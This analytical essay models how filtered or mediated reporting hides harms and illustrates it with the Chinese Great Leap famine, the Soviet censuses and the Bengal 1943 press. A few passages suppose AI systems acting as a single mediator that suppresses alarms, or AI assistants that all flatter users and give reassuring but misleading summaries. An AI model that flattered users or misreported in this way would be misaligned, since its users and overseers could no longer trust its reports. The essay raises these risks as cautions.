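One AI system behind many outlets doesn't always make coordination harder. If everyone knows that it gives all residents the same text, residents who read an accurate warning would also know that others had seen it. A false reassurance would spread in the same way, so the quality of that one report matters more. When each resident gets an individual summary, people can fail to coordinate even if most of the summaries are accurate, because they don't know what others were told.

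### Five channels and one mediator

A numerical example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a well-informed person gives a slow harm a prior probability of 20 percent, before hearing any news. Five channels might report the harm. Each has a 60 percent chance of raising an alarm if the harm is real and a 5 percent chance if it isn't.

If the channels are honest and independent, each misses a real harm with probability 0.4, and all five miss it with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. At least one alarm therefore sounds in 99 percent of harmful cases, but also in 23 percent of harmless ones.

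Passive decay, such as newsrooms losing staff, lowers each channel's chance of catching a real harm from 0.6 to 0.2. The chance that all five miss it is then 0.8⁵, or 0.33, so at least one catches it 67 percent of the time. The five weak channels still do fairly well together because their chances of catching the harm are independent.

In the next case, all five channels stay at full strength, but their alarms pass through one mediator. The mediator blocks all of them in 90 percent of harmful cases and lets all of them through in the other 10 percent. At least one alarm therefore reaches the public in 0.1 × 0.99, or 9.9 percent, of harmful cases. Adding a sixth channel behind the same mediator would raise this to just under 10 percent. Adding one outside the mediator's reach would raise it to 64 percent, because the public would miss the harm only if no alarm arrived from the first five (probability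 0.901) and the sixth channel also missed it (0.4).

Much of the damage comes from the alarms failing together. If each channel had its own mediator that independently blocked 90 percent of alarms, an alarm would get through in 27 percent of harmful cases. Even an honest mediator does damage if the five channels just repeat what it finds. The public then hears of only the 60 percent of harms that the mediator detects, which is less than under passive decay. The public also can't use one channel to confirm another's alarm. Five independent alarms would make the harm almost certain, but with five copies of one alarm its probability is only 75 percent.

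### What silence tells the public

Most of the time readers hear no alarm, and what they should conclude from that depends on how the reporting channels are arranged. Suppose 200 of 1,000 towns have the harm. If the channels are honest and independent, about 2 of the harmed towns and 619 of the others hear no alarm. A resident of a town that hears no alarm should then put the probability of harm at 2 in 621, or 0.3 percent, down from 20 percent.

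When the mediator blocks 90 percent of alarms, true or false, 180 of the harmed towns and 782 of the others hear nothing, so the probability of harm in a silent town is 180 in 962, or 18.7 percent. Much like Besley and Prat's voters, a resident who knows about the blocking learns almost nothing from the silence, and her estimate stays near her initial 20 percent. A resident who trusts the channels still puts the probability of harm at 0.3 percent, which is too low by a factor of more than 50. Under passive decay that the resident knows about, the probability of harm given silence is 9.6 percent.

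| Arrangement | Harmful cases in which an alarm reaches the public | Probability of harm after silence, for readers who know the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest, independent channels | 99% | 0.3% |
| Passive decay in all five | 67% | 9.6% |
| One honest mediator that all five repeat | 60% | 9.5% |
| One mediator that blocks alarms 90% of the time | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| The same mediator, plus one outside channel | 64% | 8.8% |

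Knowing about the blocking protects a resident from false comfort and may lead her to act, but it doesn't restore the alarm. If a private laboratory test costs 10 and would save her a loss of 100 if the water is bad, it is worth buying when the probability of harm is above 10 percent. The resident who knows about the blocking therefore buys the test, and the trusting resident doesn't. Under passive decay, the probability is 9.6 percent, so the test isn't quite worth buying.

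The 18.7 percent figure assumes that the mediator blocks false alarms as readily as true ones. A mediator that had a stake in the report and knew which alarms were true might let the false ones through, since an investigation would clear it. The probability of harm given silence would then be 22.5 percent, slightly above the starting point. Readers who understood this would treat silence as mildly bad news, as Milgrom's customers do.

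The outside channel also has to overcome residents' trust in the other five. When it sounds an alarm and the five controlled channels stay silent, a resident who knows about the blocking puts the probability of harm at 73 percent. One who believes all six channels are honest puts it at 3.8 percent, because the five silences lead her to think the alarm is a mistake. With the extra channel, a warning again appears in 64 percent of harmful cases, but residents who trust all the channels still won't believe it. However, one alarm against five silences is about four and a half times as likely if someone is blocking the five channels as it is if they are honest, so a resident who thinks blocking is possible should grow more suspicious each time it happens.

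The 90 percent blocking rate is an assumption, and none of this shows how much blocking actually occurs. With 50 percent blocking, the public would hear about 49 percent of harms. The result also depends on whether the mediator makes a fresh decision every year. If it did, and the harm lasted eight years, the chance of at least one alarm would rise from 9.9 to 57 percent. If it left out the same substance for the same reason every year, the chance would stay at 9.9 percent.

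The models also don't show how real readers think, because they assume that Prendergast's supervisor, Milgrom's customers and Edmond's population all reason perfectly about the motives of the people informing them. A real reader may never have wondered who writes her summary, and would then put the probability at 0.3 percent. If she thinks honest channels and 90 percent blocking are equally likely, silence should leave her at 11.5 percent, which is enough to justify the test. Only experiments on people can show which kind of reader is more common.

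## China, 1958–1961: inflated harvest reports and a hidden famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China within a few years. It merged villages into large people's communes and moved millions of farm workers into steelmaking, irrigation and city factories. Grain output soon collapsed, but the state went on collecting grain as if it had risen. China's leaders were a real example of the readers the models describe. They knew that harvest reports were exaggerated and corrected for it, but by far too little.

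Fan and colleagues cite estimates of 16 to 30 million deaths. Zhou Xun's *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (2016) cites historians whose figures run from 36 to 55 million. Fan and colleagues also compare each year's death rate with the 1955–57 average, and estimate about 1 million excess deaths in 1958, 4.08 million in 1959, 10.12 million in 1960 and 2.12 million in 1961. These estimates use official population data published in 1983 and add up to about 17 million, near the bottom of the range. The central government organized no systematic relief until 1961, after most of the victims had died.

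### Competing to report the largest harvest

In early 1958 Mao attacked colleagues who had asked for a slower pace. Premier Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who helped run economic planning, had to confess openly that they had been too cautious. Henan province's party leader, Pan Fusheng, lost his post for similar caution, while Ke Qingshi, who was enthusiastic about the faster pace, was promoted to the Politburo. Officials had seen this happen when they decided what to report about their own harvests.

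On 8 June 1958, officials of a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tons per hectare. By the end of the month, a claim from Hebei had reached 38 tons. In September, Guangdong reported about 450 tons of rice per hectare, or 45 kilograms per square metre. The national average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tons per hectare. People called making such a claim "launching a sputnik", after the Soviet satellite. The claims could escalate without anyone organizing a contest, because each official needed only to beat the last one. An official who reported an honest yield looked like either a bad manager or a critic of Mao.

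All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures over-reported their 1958 output, from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong. Together the 22 provinces reported 417 million tons, but officials later recalculated their harvests at 186 million. Anhui, Hebei, Hubei and Jiangsu all reported exactly 22.5 million tons, although their recalculated harvests ranged from 8.4 to 11.1 million. The reported figure equals 45 billion jin, a Chinese unit of half a kilogram, and such a round number looks much more like a target than a measurement.

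### Why no other channel corrected the figures

The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices of its own and depended on local bureaus, which during the Great Leap Forward answered to the leaders whose results they measured. Xue Muqiao, the national director, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them. If they followed his advice, provincial offices had accurate records throughout the famine.

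The central government controlled the newspapers, which were full of stories about record harvests. A leader in Beijing who checked the provinces' reports against the newspapers would have found that they agreed, because both repeated the same officials' claims. Leaders also toured the countryside, but local officials staged what they saw.

Grain prices couldn't reveal the famine either. In an open market, prices rise when food runs short, whether or not officials admit it. But in 1953 the state had made itself the only legal buyer and seller of grain and closed the private markets, so prices stayed where planners set them.

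Villagers wrote letters of complaint. Zhou found a Guizhou police report in which a local party secretary had ordered officers to confiscate about 100 complaints to higher authorities. One of them, written to Mao by a member of the local propaganda department, described mass starvation and exaggerated output, and its author was sent to hard labour. In the first half of February 1959, the Shandong party committee handled 266 complaints, all about food shortages. Some had come to it directly, and others had reached the party's Central Committee in Beijing, which passed them down to the province they were about.

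Officials doctored the death counts too. The famine killed over 85,000 people in Anhui's Taihe county during 1960, of whom a local official admitted to only 68,000. A party secretary in one of its districts declared the true number top secret, and his district reported only a third of its deaths. Even the false county figure was high enough to give anyone who read it reason for alarm.

In July and August 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan. (Fan and colleagues date the meeting to November, but it took place before officials reported that year's autumn harvest.) The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticizing the Leap and the false yields, and Mao purged him. Peng had not mentioned famine, and if Mao would purge a minister for questioning the yields, a county official had little to gain by reporting deaths. A few local officials did report grain shortages in 1959. The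 central authorities asked them to find their own solutions, and some months later the officials reported that the problem was under control, although it had got worse.

### How the reports took food from the villages

Between 1955 and 1957 the state set grain levies by each piece of land's normal yield, fixed them for three years, and let farmers keep the rest of a good harvest. From 1958 officials set the levy by the harvest they expected in the coming year, which made exaggerated estimates dangerous. A village that harvests 100 tons and owes 30 percent, roughly the usual share in the mid-1950s, hands over 30 tons and keeps 70. If its officials have promised a harvest of 200 tons, it owes 60 and keeps 40. A planner in Beijing sees 60 tons reach the depot, which seems to confirm the report.

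In 1959 grain output fell by 15 percent, but the state collected 10 to 15 percent more grain than the year before. The leaders believed they had a surplus and worried about what to do with it. Mao proposed sowing less grain to rest the land, and the sown area fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. China also exported more grain that year than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s, in exchange for machinery and equipment.

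| Year | Net grain exports (million tons) | Estimated excess deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1.9 | part of the baseline |
| 1958 | 2.7 | about 1 |
| 1959 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| 1961 | −4.5 (net imports) | 2.1 |

The grain China exported in 1959 would have fed about 21 million people for a year at a meagre ration of 200 kilograms each. State granaries still held 16.5 million tons in 1960.

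### Correcting by too little

On 16 November 1958, Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao an estimate of that year's harvest. Tan knew that local officials exaggerated, and he said he had allowed for it. He gave a cautious estimate of 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real harvest was about 200 million. If he was working from the provinces' claims of 417 million tons, he can't have discounted them much.

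Sen wrote that, as the famine approached its peak, the authorities believed they had 100 million tons more grain than they did. Tan's error was larger, at 225 million tons, but the figures don't necessarily conflict, because Tan was estimating a single harvest in late 1958 and Sen was describing a later time. Some local officials had begun to report modest declines by 1960, so the error had probably shrunk, but it was still large enough to keep grain moving out of hungry provinces.

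Tan discounted the claims as the economists' models describe. He knew they were too high but misjudged by how much. He had no reliable harvest figures to compare them with, and he was writing to a man who believed that competition over records, even inflated ones, was good for morale.

Cutting every province's claim by the right average would not have solved the problem either. A 55 percent cut would have given the right total for the 22 provinces, but it would have credited Shandong with 22 million tons when it had 12, and Jilin with under 3 million when it had more than 5. A planner using those figures would have taken grain from Shandong to relieve a shortage in Jilin that didn't exist. Prendergast's supervisor loses information in the same way, and in China the planners lost track of where people were starving.

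### How the news reached Mao

In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local officials had collected far too much grain and brutally punished peasants who resisted. When people began to starve, the same officials hid the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of it on 24 October 1960, six months after most of those people had died.

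Mao then asked colleagues in the central leadership to visit different regions. He also asked his own bodyguards to go home to their villages and tell him what they saw, which suggests that he no longer trusted his colleagues to tell him the truth. The guards were a crude but independent source of information, since they owed their jobs to him and had no harvest figures to defend.

Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful man in the party, spent two months of early 1961 in Hunan, his home province. Fan and colleagues credit this visit with convincing him, and then the other top leaders, of how badly officials had inflated the yields and how far the famine had spread. Local officials must have found a two-month visit by a native much harder to stage than an afternoon's tour. The government then cut the levies, sent millions of workers back to their villages, and raised grain imports from 66,000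 tons in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961.

Excess deaths fell by about four fifths that year, even though villages had less grain left per person than in any other year of the famine. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that relief worked. It probably did, but many of the weakest people had already died, which would have lowered the death rate even without relief.

### What grain shipments reveal about who knew

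No document records what Mao believed in each month of 1959. Fan and colleagues therefore try to infer it from what officials did with grain, assuming that people who know of a famine will act to relieve it. Their test depends on who controlled which shipments. The central government decided throughout how much grain left each province for other provinces or for export. Before 1958 it also decided how much resale grain, meaning collected grain returned to hungry villages, each province received. From 1958 the provinces decided how much to return. Local officials ran the granaries from day to day, and Li Xiannian, then a vice premier, later said that they commonly used stored grain without telling Beijing.

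The test covers 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966. For each year, Fan and colleagues estimate how strongly each kind of shipment responded to the severity of a province's shortage. They control for permanent differences between provinces, nationwide changes, population, urbanization, the size of the levy and rainfall. The table shows the response to every 100 tons by which a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

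| Year | Grain the centre took out of the province | Grain resold to its villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 28 tons less | 22 tons more |
| 1956 | 29 tons less | 26 tons more |
| 1958 | no clear change | 13 tons more |
| 1959 | no clear change | 15 tons more |
| 1960 | no clear change | 11 tons more |
| 1961 | 12 tons less | 5 tons more |

When floods ruined harvests in several provinces in 1954 and 1956, Beijing controlled both kinds of shipment and used both to help. In 1959 and 1960 the provinces sent more grain back to their worst-hit villages, while Beijing went on taking grain as if those provinces were no worse off than the others. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine by 1959 at the latest and that Beijing didn't know until about the end of 1960.

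Fan and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they repeated the test with data other than harvest figures. They used official death rates, the number of people born in each year according to the 1990 census, and the child deaths that some 460,000 women recalled in a 1988 survey. They also found that provincial grain stocks fell most where the famine was worst, which fits with officials quietly emptying their granaries.

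Provincial officials were therefore hiding the famine while also relieving it. They couldn't relieve it by much, because a large shipment would have exposed the stocks they had misreported. Resale grain replaced only 15 tons of every 100 tons of missing harvest.

The same pattern could have other causes. The 1958 reform that gave provinces control of resale also fixed their deliveries to the centre, starting from 1957 levels, and a province could get more help only in a severe emergency. The centre's failure to respond may therefore be partly due to these fixed terms. False reports could still have contributed, because a province that had announced a record harvest would not then declare an emergency.

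When Fan and colleagues measure the famine by deaths, the centre appears to have taken more grain from the worst-hit provinces in 1959. But taking grain from a province causes deaths there, so the shipments may have partly produced this pattern, which would make it weak evidence of what Beijing had learned. Their harvest measure is less prone to this problem, and with it they find no clear response in either direction.

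The hardest assumption to defend is that a government aware of the famine would have sent relief. The table would have the same blank whether the government did not know about the famine or knew and chose to export grain instead.

### Rigid quotas and ambitious officials

Meng, Qian and Yared argue in their 2010 working paper, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, that a planned economy could have produced the famine with much less deception. They start from the findings that food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to survive and that regions producing more food per person had higher death rates, the reverse of the usual pattern.

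A quota set in advance can produce that reversal. In a simplified example, people in two provinces each need 200 kilograms of grain a year. The planner expects harvests of 400 kilograms per person in the first province and 250 in the second, and sets quotas to take everything above 200, so the quotas are 200 and 50. Both harvests then fall 20 percent short. The first province harvests 320 kilograms per person and keeps 120, while the second harvests 200 and keeps 150. More people starve in the more fertile province, even though every official reported honestly.

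Fan and colleagues reply that procurement could adjust to output. From 1954 to 1958, a province that lost 100 tons of output handed over roughly 25 to 30 tons less. This relationship disappeared in 1959 and 1960, then returned in a weaker form in 1961 and 1962. The pattern is good evidence against the claim that quotas never changed, but it doesn't fully answer Meng, Qian and Yared's argument, which concerns a shock to the whole country. In 1954 the state could help the flooded provinces by collecting about 3.5 million tons more from the others. In 1959 output fell almost everywhere, so far fewer provinces had grain to spare, and by 1961 imports had given planners some flexibility again. The two accounts also overlap, because Meng, Qian and Yared's planner has trouble both collecting new information and responding to it.

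A second rival account points to officials' career incentives. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces run by full members of the Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked one step lower and had more to gain from pleasing Mao. It reported that the alternates collected more excess grain and that more people died under them. The editors of the American Political Science Review, which published the paper, have since warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that errors may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) used a different method, comparing officials ranked just above and just below the line between the two grades, and again found that rank affected how much grain they took.

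If that holds, it fits easily with false reporting. An ambitious official could exaggerate his harvest and then take the villages' grain to make the exaggeration look true. In that case, correcting Mao's beliefs might not have been enough to save those villages unless he had also stopped rewarding full deliveries.

Poverty and crop failure mattered too. Ó Gráda (2007), in *Making Famine History*, notes that China's income per person in the mid-1950s was less than half the African average of the early 2000s, and that the worst famines in history have usually followed two bad harvests in a row. A richer country might have had far fewer deaths despite the same false reports.

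### Whether Mao knew enough

Zhou spent years reading party files in provincial and county archives, many of which officials have since closed. She concludes that Beijing knew well how much people were suffering and carried on.

Her earliest document is a telephone report from April 1958, before the first "sputnik" harvest claim. In it, the Central Committee's own General Office described food shortages, starvation and unrest in 16 provinces and regions. In Anhui, 1.3 million people had no food supplies, and in Shandong, more than 150,000 had fled their villages.

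According to another set of files, officials in Luliang county, Yunnan, had put most of the population to work on irrigation for more than ten hours a day with very little food. By August 1958 nearly 24,000 people had died in the surrounding region, and officials had punished people who reported the deaths. The provincial committee eventually sent Beijing an account that blamed corrupt local officials. Mao replied, "This is a good report", and added that the province had learned its lesson. The central leadership ordered that everyone in the country eat at least 2,500 calories a day. Soon afterwards the Yunnan leader who had launched the irrigation works became minister of public security.

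Zhou also quotes Mao at a party meeting that August, saying that many had died for the revolution and asking why people couldn't do the same now. The foreign minister, Chen Yi, told a Polish delegation that one had to be prepared to accept death for the sake of socialism.

These documents rule out complete ignorance, but they are weaker evidence about 1960. The shortages of April 1958 came before that summer's harvest, and a leader who heard of record yields could have thought the problem was over. Mao learned of real deaths from the Luliang report, but it described them as the result of a local mistake that the province had already corrected. Someone who believed that account could have been unaware that ten million people were dying two years later, though he would still have had reason to ask.

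Fan and colleagues argue that Mao would not have accepted millions of peasant deaths, because peasants were the base of his power and he knew that famines had brought down dynasties. This is speculation about his motives, and Zhou's quotations are evidence against it. Fan and colleagues' better evidence is the cut in the sown area. A ruthless leader who knew that grain was short might still have exported it to pay for machines, but he would hardly have told farmers to plant less. The cut shows that he believed the 1958 figures, but it is weak evidence of what he knew a year and a half later, when grain exports were still 2.7 million tons.

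People in "the centre" didn't all know the same things. Kung and Zhou, in *Political elites and hometown favoritism in famine-stricken China*, studied the birthplaces of 181 Central Committee members. Across 265 prefectures, each additional native member was associated with about 46,500 fewer famine deaths. The association was strongest for members who worked in central planning, particularly on the collection and resale of grain. Within Henan, counties with more native members received more resale grain, though their levies were no lower. Xi Zhongxun, a senior official in Beijing, reportedly asked the government of Shaanxi to send relief grain to his home county.

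These are correlations, and places that produced party leaders may have differed in other ways. Kung and Zhou tried to check for this and found no such effect for the birthplaces of members elected in 1945 or 1969, which makes it less likely that leaders' birthplaces had a lasting advantage. If the finding is right, some people in Beijing knew enough to save their own relatives and neighbours while national policy stayed the same. That knowledge did not become shared belief. An official could act privately on what he knew about one county, but after Lushan he had good reason not to find out whether his colleagues knew the same about theirs.

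The fairest reading is that Mao and the central planners had many individual warnings but no accurate national total until late 1960, and that they had made it dangerous for anyone to compile one. Fan and colleagues' test can't distinguish ignorance from unwillingness to find out, though the difference hardly mattered for the villages.

### Many reporters with one reward

The provincial officials who passed harvest reports to Beijing had helped cause the famine by taking too much grain, so they had a stake in what Beijing learned. They were rivals who never agreed to lie together, but each exaggerated because the same man rewarded all of them for reporting large harvests. If they had made honest mistakes in both directions, most of the error would have cancelled out when the 22 reports were added up. Every error was upward, so the total came to 417 million tons instead of 186 million.

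Competing AI systems could also err in the same direction if they all learn from the approval of people who can't check their answers. A mayor might ask three of them whether the city's new housing policy is working. If she knew that assistants flatter, she might discount all three answers a little, as Tan did. But she would discount them too little if she had never seen how wrong an assistant's answer could be, and the discount would not tell her which districts were in trouble.

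China's officials knew more than they reported. They moved grain in response to the shortage, and some statisticians may have kept the true figures in a drawer, as Xue had advised. When the central government finally asked, there was evidence to find. An AI system that turns thousands of raw records directly into one reassuring paragraph may leave no second set of figures. To check its report later, people would need the raw records in a form they could read and add up.

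Mao's bodyguards could also succeed because famine is easy to recognize. A man who went home in late 1960 could see for himself that his village was starving, whereas he would have needed statistics to detect the harm in the town with the contaminated wells.

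## The Soviet census of 1937 and the press in Bengal in 1943

In China, local officials gave the leadership false figures. In the Soviet Union of the 1930s, false figures mostly went from the leadership to the public, and statisticians who produced an accurate figure were killed for it. When Bengal faced famine under British rule, officials in London, Delhi and Calcutta had warnings but controlled only part of the press.

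### A census that found too few people

The Soviet famine of 1932–33 followed Stalin's campaign to force peasants into collective farms. Moscow received reports of it. *The 1937 census and the limits of Stalinist rule* (Merridale, 1996) cites police reports and a mass of petitions begging for relief. The state's statisticians also knew that the population had fallen. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) shows from archive documents that they estimated it at 160.5 million at the start of 1934, down from a year earlier.

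That same month Stalin told a party congress that the population had reached 168 million. Mikhail Kurman, who worked in the statistical office, later recalled that Stalin had added about 8 million on his own initiative and told the head of the office that he himself knew which figure to give. In December 1935 Stalin claimed that the population was growing by about 3 million a year. Together the two claims implied a population of about 177 million by January 1937, when the country held its first census in more than ten years.

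A census is harder to distort than a death register because it counts the living. In 1933 street cleaners in Kiev picked up 9,472 bodies, and the authorities disposed of 5,481 of them without registering the deaths, on the prosecutor's instructions. Those deaths still lowered the population count in the 1937 census.

Enumerators counted 162 million people. When the low totals came in, Ivan Kraval', the head of the statistical office, ordered new checks. Staff went back over 25,000 settlements and found only 4,887 people they had missed. On 11 February Kraval' sent the result to Stalin and Molotov, the head of the government. His *Report on the Census* (Kraval' 1937) defended the count and blamed the gap on sloppy registration of births and deaths. He put the result in the best light he could, noting that the population had grown by 1 percent a year, faster than in England, Germany, France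 or the United States. To explain the worst results in farming regions, including rural Ukraine and Kazakhstan, he pointed to the expulsion of kulaks (the official term for better-off peasants) and their resistance to collectivization. The published extracts never mention famine, but readers could have guessed at it from the regional totals. Kazakhstan's population had fallen by 16 percent since 1926, while that of the whole country had grown by 10 percent.

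The framing didn't save him. In March police arrested Kurman and three other senior census officials, and Kraval' soon followed. Tolts records that the authorities executed three successive heads of the office between 1937 and 1939. In September the government annulled the census, and Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Lost Census* quotes its announcement of "crude violations of the principles of statistical science". Merridale thinks the main reason was the evidence of famine deaths. But the census had also asked about religion, and 57 percent of those who answered said they were believers, which was embarrassing in itself.

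### Making the next count fit

The office counted the population again in January 1939. According to Statmuseum's *Censuses on the brink of the War*, the office's new head reported 167.3 million people to Stalin on 10 February. A month later Stalin announced 170 million, and the official total was 170.6 million.

| Start of year | Stalin's claims | The office's own figure | What the public read |
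|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 168 million | 160.5 million (estimate) | 168 million |
| 1937 | about 177 million (168 million plus 3 million a year) | 162.0 million (count) | No total; the government annulled the census |
| 1939 | 170 million | 167.3 to 167.6 million (count) | 170.6 million |

The difference of 15 million in the 1937 row is not a death toll, because half of it already existed in 1934, when Stalin inflated the estimate.

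Tolts, in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census*, describes how officials raised the count. They added people from "control forms", slips meant to catch anyone the enumerators had missed, and probably often did so without justification. Then they added another 1 percent to the total to correct a supposed undercount. They also counted about 759,000 prisoners from Russian labour camps as residents of Ukraine and Kazakhstan. This hid how many prisoners the northern and eastern camps held and concealed some of the population losses in the two republics. The prisoners added to Kazakhstan's count made up 6 percent of its official population. Scholars' corrected totals for the whole country range from 167.6 to 168.9 million, and Tolts favours the lowest. If he is right, the country had fewer people in 1939 than Stalin had announced five years before.

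Falsifying the census on this scale took many people, and one of them later revealed it. A former head of a regional statistical office reached the West after the war and, under the name "P. Galin", wrote in 1951 that officials had used the control forms to inflate the count. Two years later another émigré, the economist Vasily Marchenko, replied that faking a census's basic totals would be too complicated and risky even for the Soviet statistical service. Galin's claim sounded less plausible than the official number, and most specialists agreed with Marchenko until the archives opened and showed that Galin was right. If a single program had processed the forms, there might have been no regional official to reveal the fraud.

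### Fifty years of secrecy

The 1937 total stayed secret for about fifty years, until glasnost, the loosening of censorship that began in 1987. Even then, the leaders of the statistical committee insisted that nothing had survived. Tolts learned the number privately from Andrei Volkov, who ran the demography department at the committee's research institute.

Demographers could then estimate the death toll. They start from a census they trust, work out how many people the country should have had by the next one at normal birth and death rates, and compare that with the count. The shortfall includes both people who died in the famine and children who were never born, so demographers have to estimate the two separately, using registers that missed many deaths. In 1946 Frank Lorimer, without the 1937 figures, had estimated 4 to 5 million famine deaths. Sergei Maksudov, also without them, put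 the figure at 9.8 million, give or take 3 million. Evgeny Andreev, Leonid Darsky and Tatyana Kharkova, who used the archives, found roughly 8 million excess deaths in 1932–33, and Tolts cites a later estimate of about 7 million for collectivization and the famine together. Merridale doubts that any statistics of these deaths can be complete.

The same office later hid a gradual rise in mortality. In 1967 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced that average life expectancy had reached 70 years. According to Tolts, it had been falling since 1965. The office's usual two-year tables gave 69.3 and 69.4, so it published a table for the single year from mid-1970 to mid-1971, which gave 70. Between 1973 and 1976 the infant death rate rose from 26.4 to 31.4 per thousand births. The office stopped publishing the rate after 1975, while its yearbooks kept repeating the same reassuring sentence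 about child survival.

Foreign demographers noticed the missing tables. They were like Milgrom's customers, who know that the salesman has data and treat his silence as bad news. But in the same years the Soviet military also censored figures on age, sex and migration, even the sex of newborns, because it considered them strategic. A missing table could mean that children were dying or that the military wanted the figures kept secret, and outsiders couldn't always tell which.

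### Jones and Duranty

Foreign newspapers had reported the famine while it was happening. In March 1933 Gareth Jones, a 27-year-old Welsh journalist, walked through Ukrainian villages, and on 29 March he issued a press release in Berlin, under his own name, describing widespread famine. Malcolm Muggeridge's reports appeared unsigned in the *Manchester Guardian* at about the same time.

Within days Walter Duranty, the *New York Times* Moscow bureau chief, who had won a Pulitzer Prize the year before, answered that Russians were hungry but not starving. Readers had to weigh a young visitor against the best-known correspondent in Moscow. Jones could write more freely because he had left the Soviet Union. Resident correspondents sent their dispatches through a Soviet censor and needed official permission to stay, so they had reason to be careful whether or not they meant to deceive. In 2003 the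 Pulitzer board declined to revoke Duranty's prize because it found no "clear and convincing evidence of deliberate deception" in the articles it had examined. Those articles came before the famine, so the finding doesn't settle what he knew in 1933.

Jones got his account past the Soviet controls on publication, but readers did not believe it because a more trusted source had already published a rival one.

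### Bengal: a half-free press

The Bengal famine of 1943–44 killed between 0.8 and 3.8 million people. Japan occupied Burma in 1942 and cut off its rice, and officials had removed rice and destroyed boats along the coast so that an invading army couldn't use them.

Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, judges that the press was neither free nor silenced. Censors withheld the scale of the October 1942 cyclone until the following January because the details might have helped the Japanese. The authorities closed or censored newspapers that backed the Quit India movement for independence, and fined or jailed their editors. But they did not ban reports of the famine, or newspapers they didn't consider subversive. Ó Gráda suggests that democracies and semi-democracies may lose the protection Sen describes in wartime.

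Other accounts describe tighter control. Rana and Nagpal (2024) write of a news blackout, meant to deny Germany and Japan material for propaganda, and some say that the censor forbade the word "famine". Any such ban did not stop *Amrita Bazar Patrika*, a leading Calcutta daily, from declaring in an August 1943 editorial that the famine conditions of 1770 had returned. That month, the business of the Council of State (1943), the upper house in Delhi, included a motion about the blocking of a statement on Bengal's food by Syama Prasad Mukherjee, an opposition politician. So editors could print a great deal, but they could not know in advance what would get them into trouble.

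The official line was that Bengal had enough rice and that hoarders were holding it back. H. S. Suhrawardy, the provincial minister for food supplies, said in May that this doctrine "must be preached ad nauseam". An earlier draft of *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* quotes him later defending it on the grounds that talk of shortage would only have caused panic, more hoarding and higher prices. He had some evidence for this. In February another minister had announced that Bengal needed 9.3 million tons of rice and would harvest 6.9 million, and the price had jumped.

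The reassurance also reached people who could have sent food. In early July Suhrawardy warned a conference in Delhi that Bengal was in the grip of a very great famine, and delegates from other provinces applauded the claim that hoarding was the only reason people were starving. On 31 July the war cabinet in London also blamed hoarding when it turned down most of the grain requested by Leo Amery, the Secretary of State for India. It offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would be held in Colombo pending instructions.

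### What the photographs changed

*The Statesman*, a British-owned Calcutta daily, had repeated the official line for months. Its coverage began to shift in early July, and on 22 August its editor, Ian Stephens, printed photographs of starving people in the city's streets. Rana and Nagpal say he argued that the censorship rules didn't cover photographs. From then on both papers reported starvation often and in detail.

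The news took about a month to reach Britain. *The Statesman* complained on 5 October that censorship had kept the British public from knowing there was a famine until about two weeks earlier. *Famine devastates Bengal; 150 die daily in Calcutta* (Briggs, 1943), a United Press dispatch of 18 September, carried the news to American readers. On 23 September Amery spoke in the House of Commons of "the menace of famine" and a Calcutta death rate 30 percent above normal. According to Hansard (1943), the official record of Parliament, the MP Reginald Sorensen asked whether the public had been led to think the shortage was less severe than it was and mostly due to hoarding. When Sorensen pressed him about hoarding, Amery said he couldn't hear the question.

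The next day the war cabinet decided that it could not divert ships to carry grain to India before the next Indian harvest. The British public had known of the famine for only a few days, so the decision is a poor test of public pressure in Britain. But it shows that the photographs, a month old and already famous, had not persuaded the cabinet to divert ships.

Relief inside Bengal grew, and by 12 October, according to Hansard, the provincial government had 2,600 free kitchens feeding 1.3 million people a day. Yet other provinces had delivered 72,000 tons of grain to Bengal in September, only about 15 percent more than the monthly average since April. Suhrawardy had promised in late August to ration food in Calcutta from October, but Amery now gave the end of November as the date. When asked, Amery could not guarantee that ships would be diverted as drastically as they would be for a famine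 in Britain. On 14 October he still spoke of "scarcity verging on famine". By 2 December the army was helping to distribute food, outlying centres had adequate supplies, and an excellent rice crop was coming in.

Some accounts credit the photographs with ending the famine, and The Statesman's *Confidence gives a feeling of better tomorrow*, the newspaper's own retelling, says they shook up the world. Their effect is hard to separate from that of other events that autumn. A new viceroy, Lord Wavell, arrived in October, the army joined the relief effort, and the harvest was good. The previous viceroy had been demanding food imports since mid-July, before any photograph appeared. I think the photographs made public denial much harder and perhaps hurried relief within Bengal.

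 The evidence doesn't support a larger claim than that.

Frederick Pethick-Lawrence, who opened the Commons debate of 4 November, said that if so many people had died in any part of the British Isles, the local member would have pressed ministers constantly, but India had no members in the House. According to Hansard, he also said that MPs found it hard to get any information except the official kind. Bengal's voters could punish their own elected ministry, but it controlled no ships.

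### What each authority controlled

| | Soviet Union | Bengal |
|---|---|---|
| The count | Annulled one census and inflated the next | Published disputed estimates, which opposition scholars attacked openly |
| Printing | Ran the domestic press and censored resident foreign reporters | Closed nationalist papers and censored war news, but left Calcutta's main dailies open |
| Movement of witnesses | Restricted the travel of reporters and starving peasants | Did not keep starving villagers out of Calcutta |
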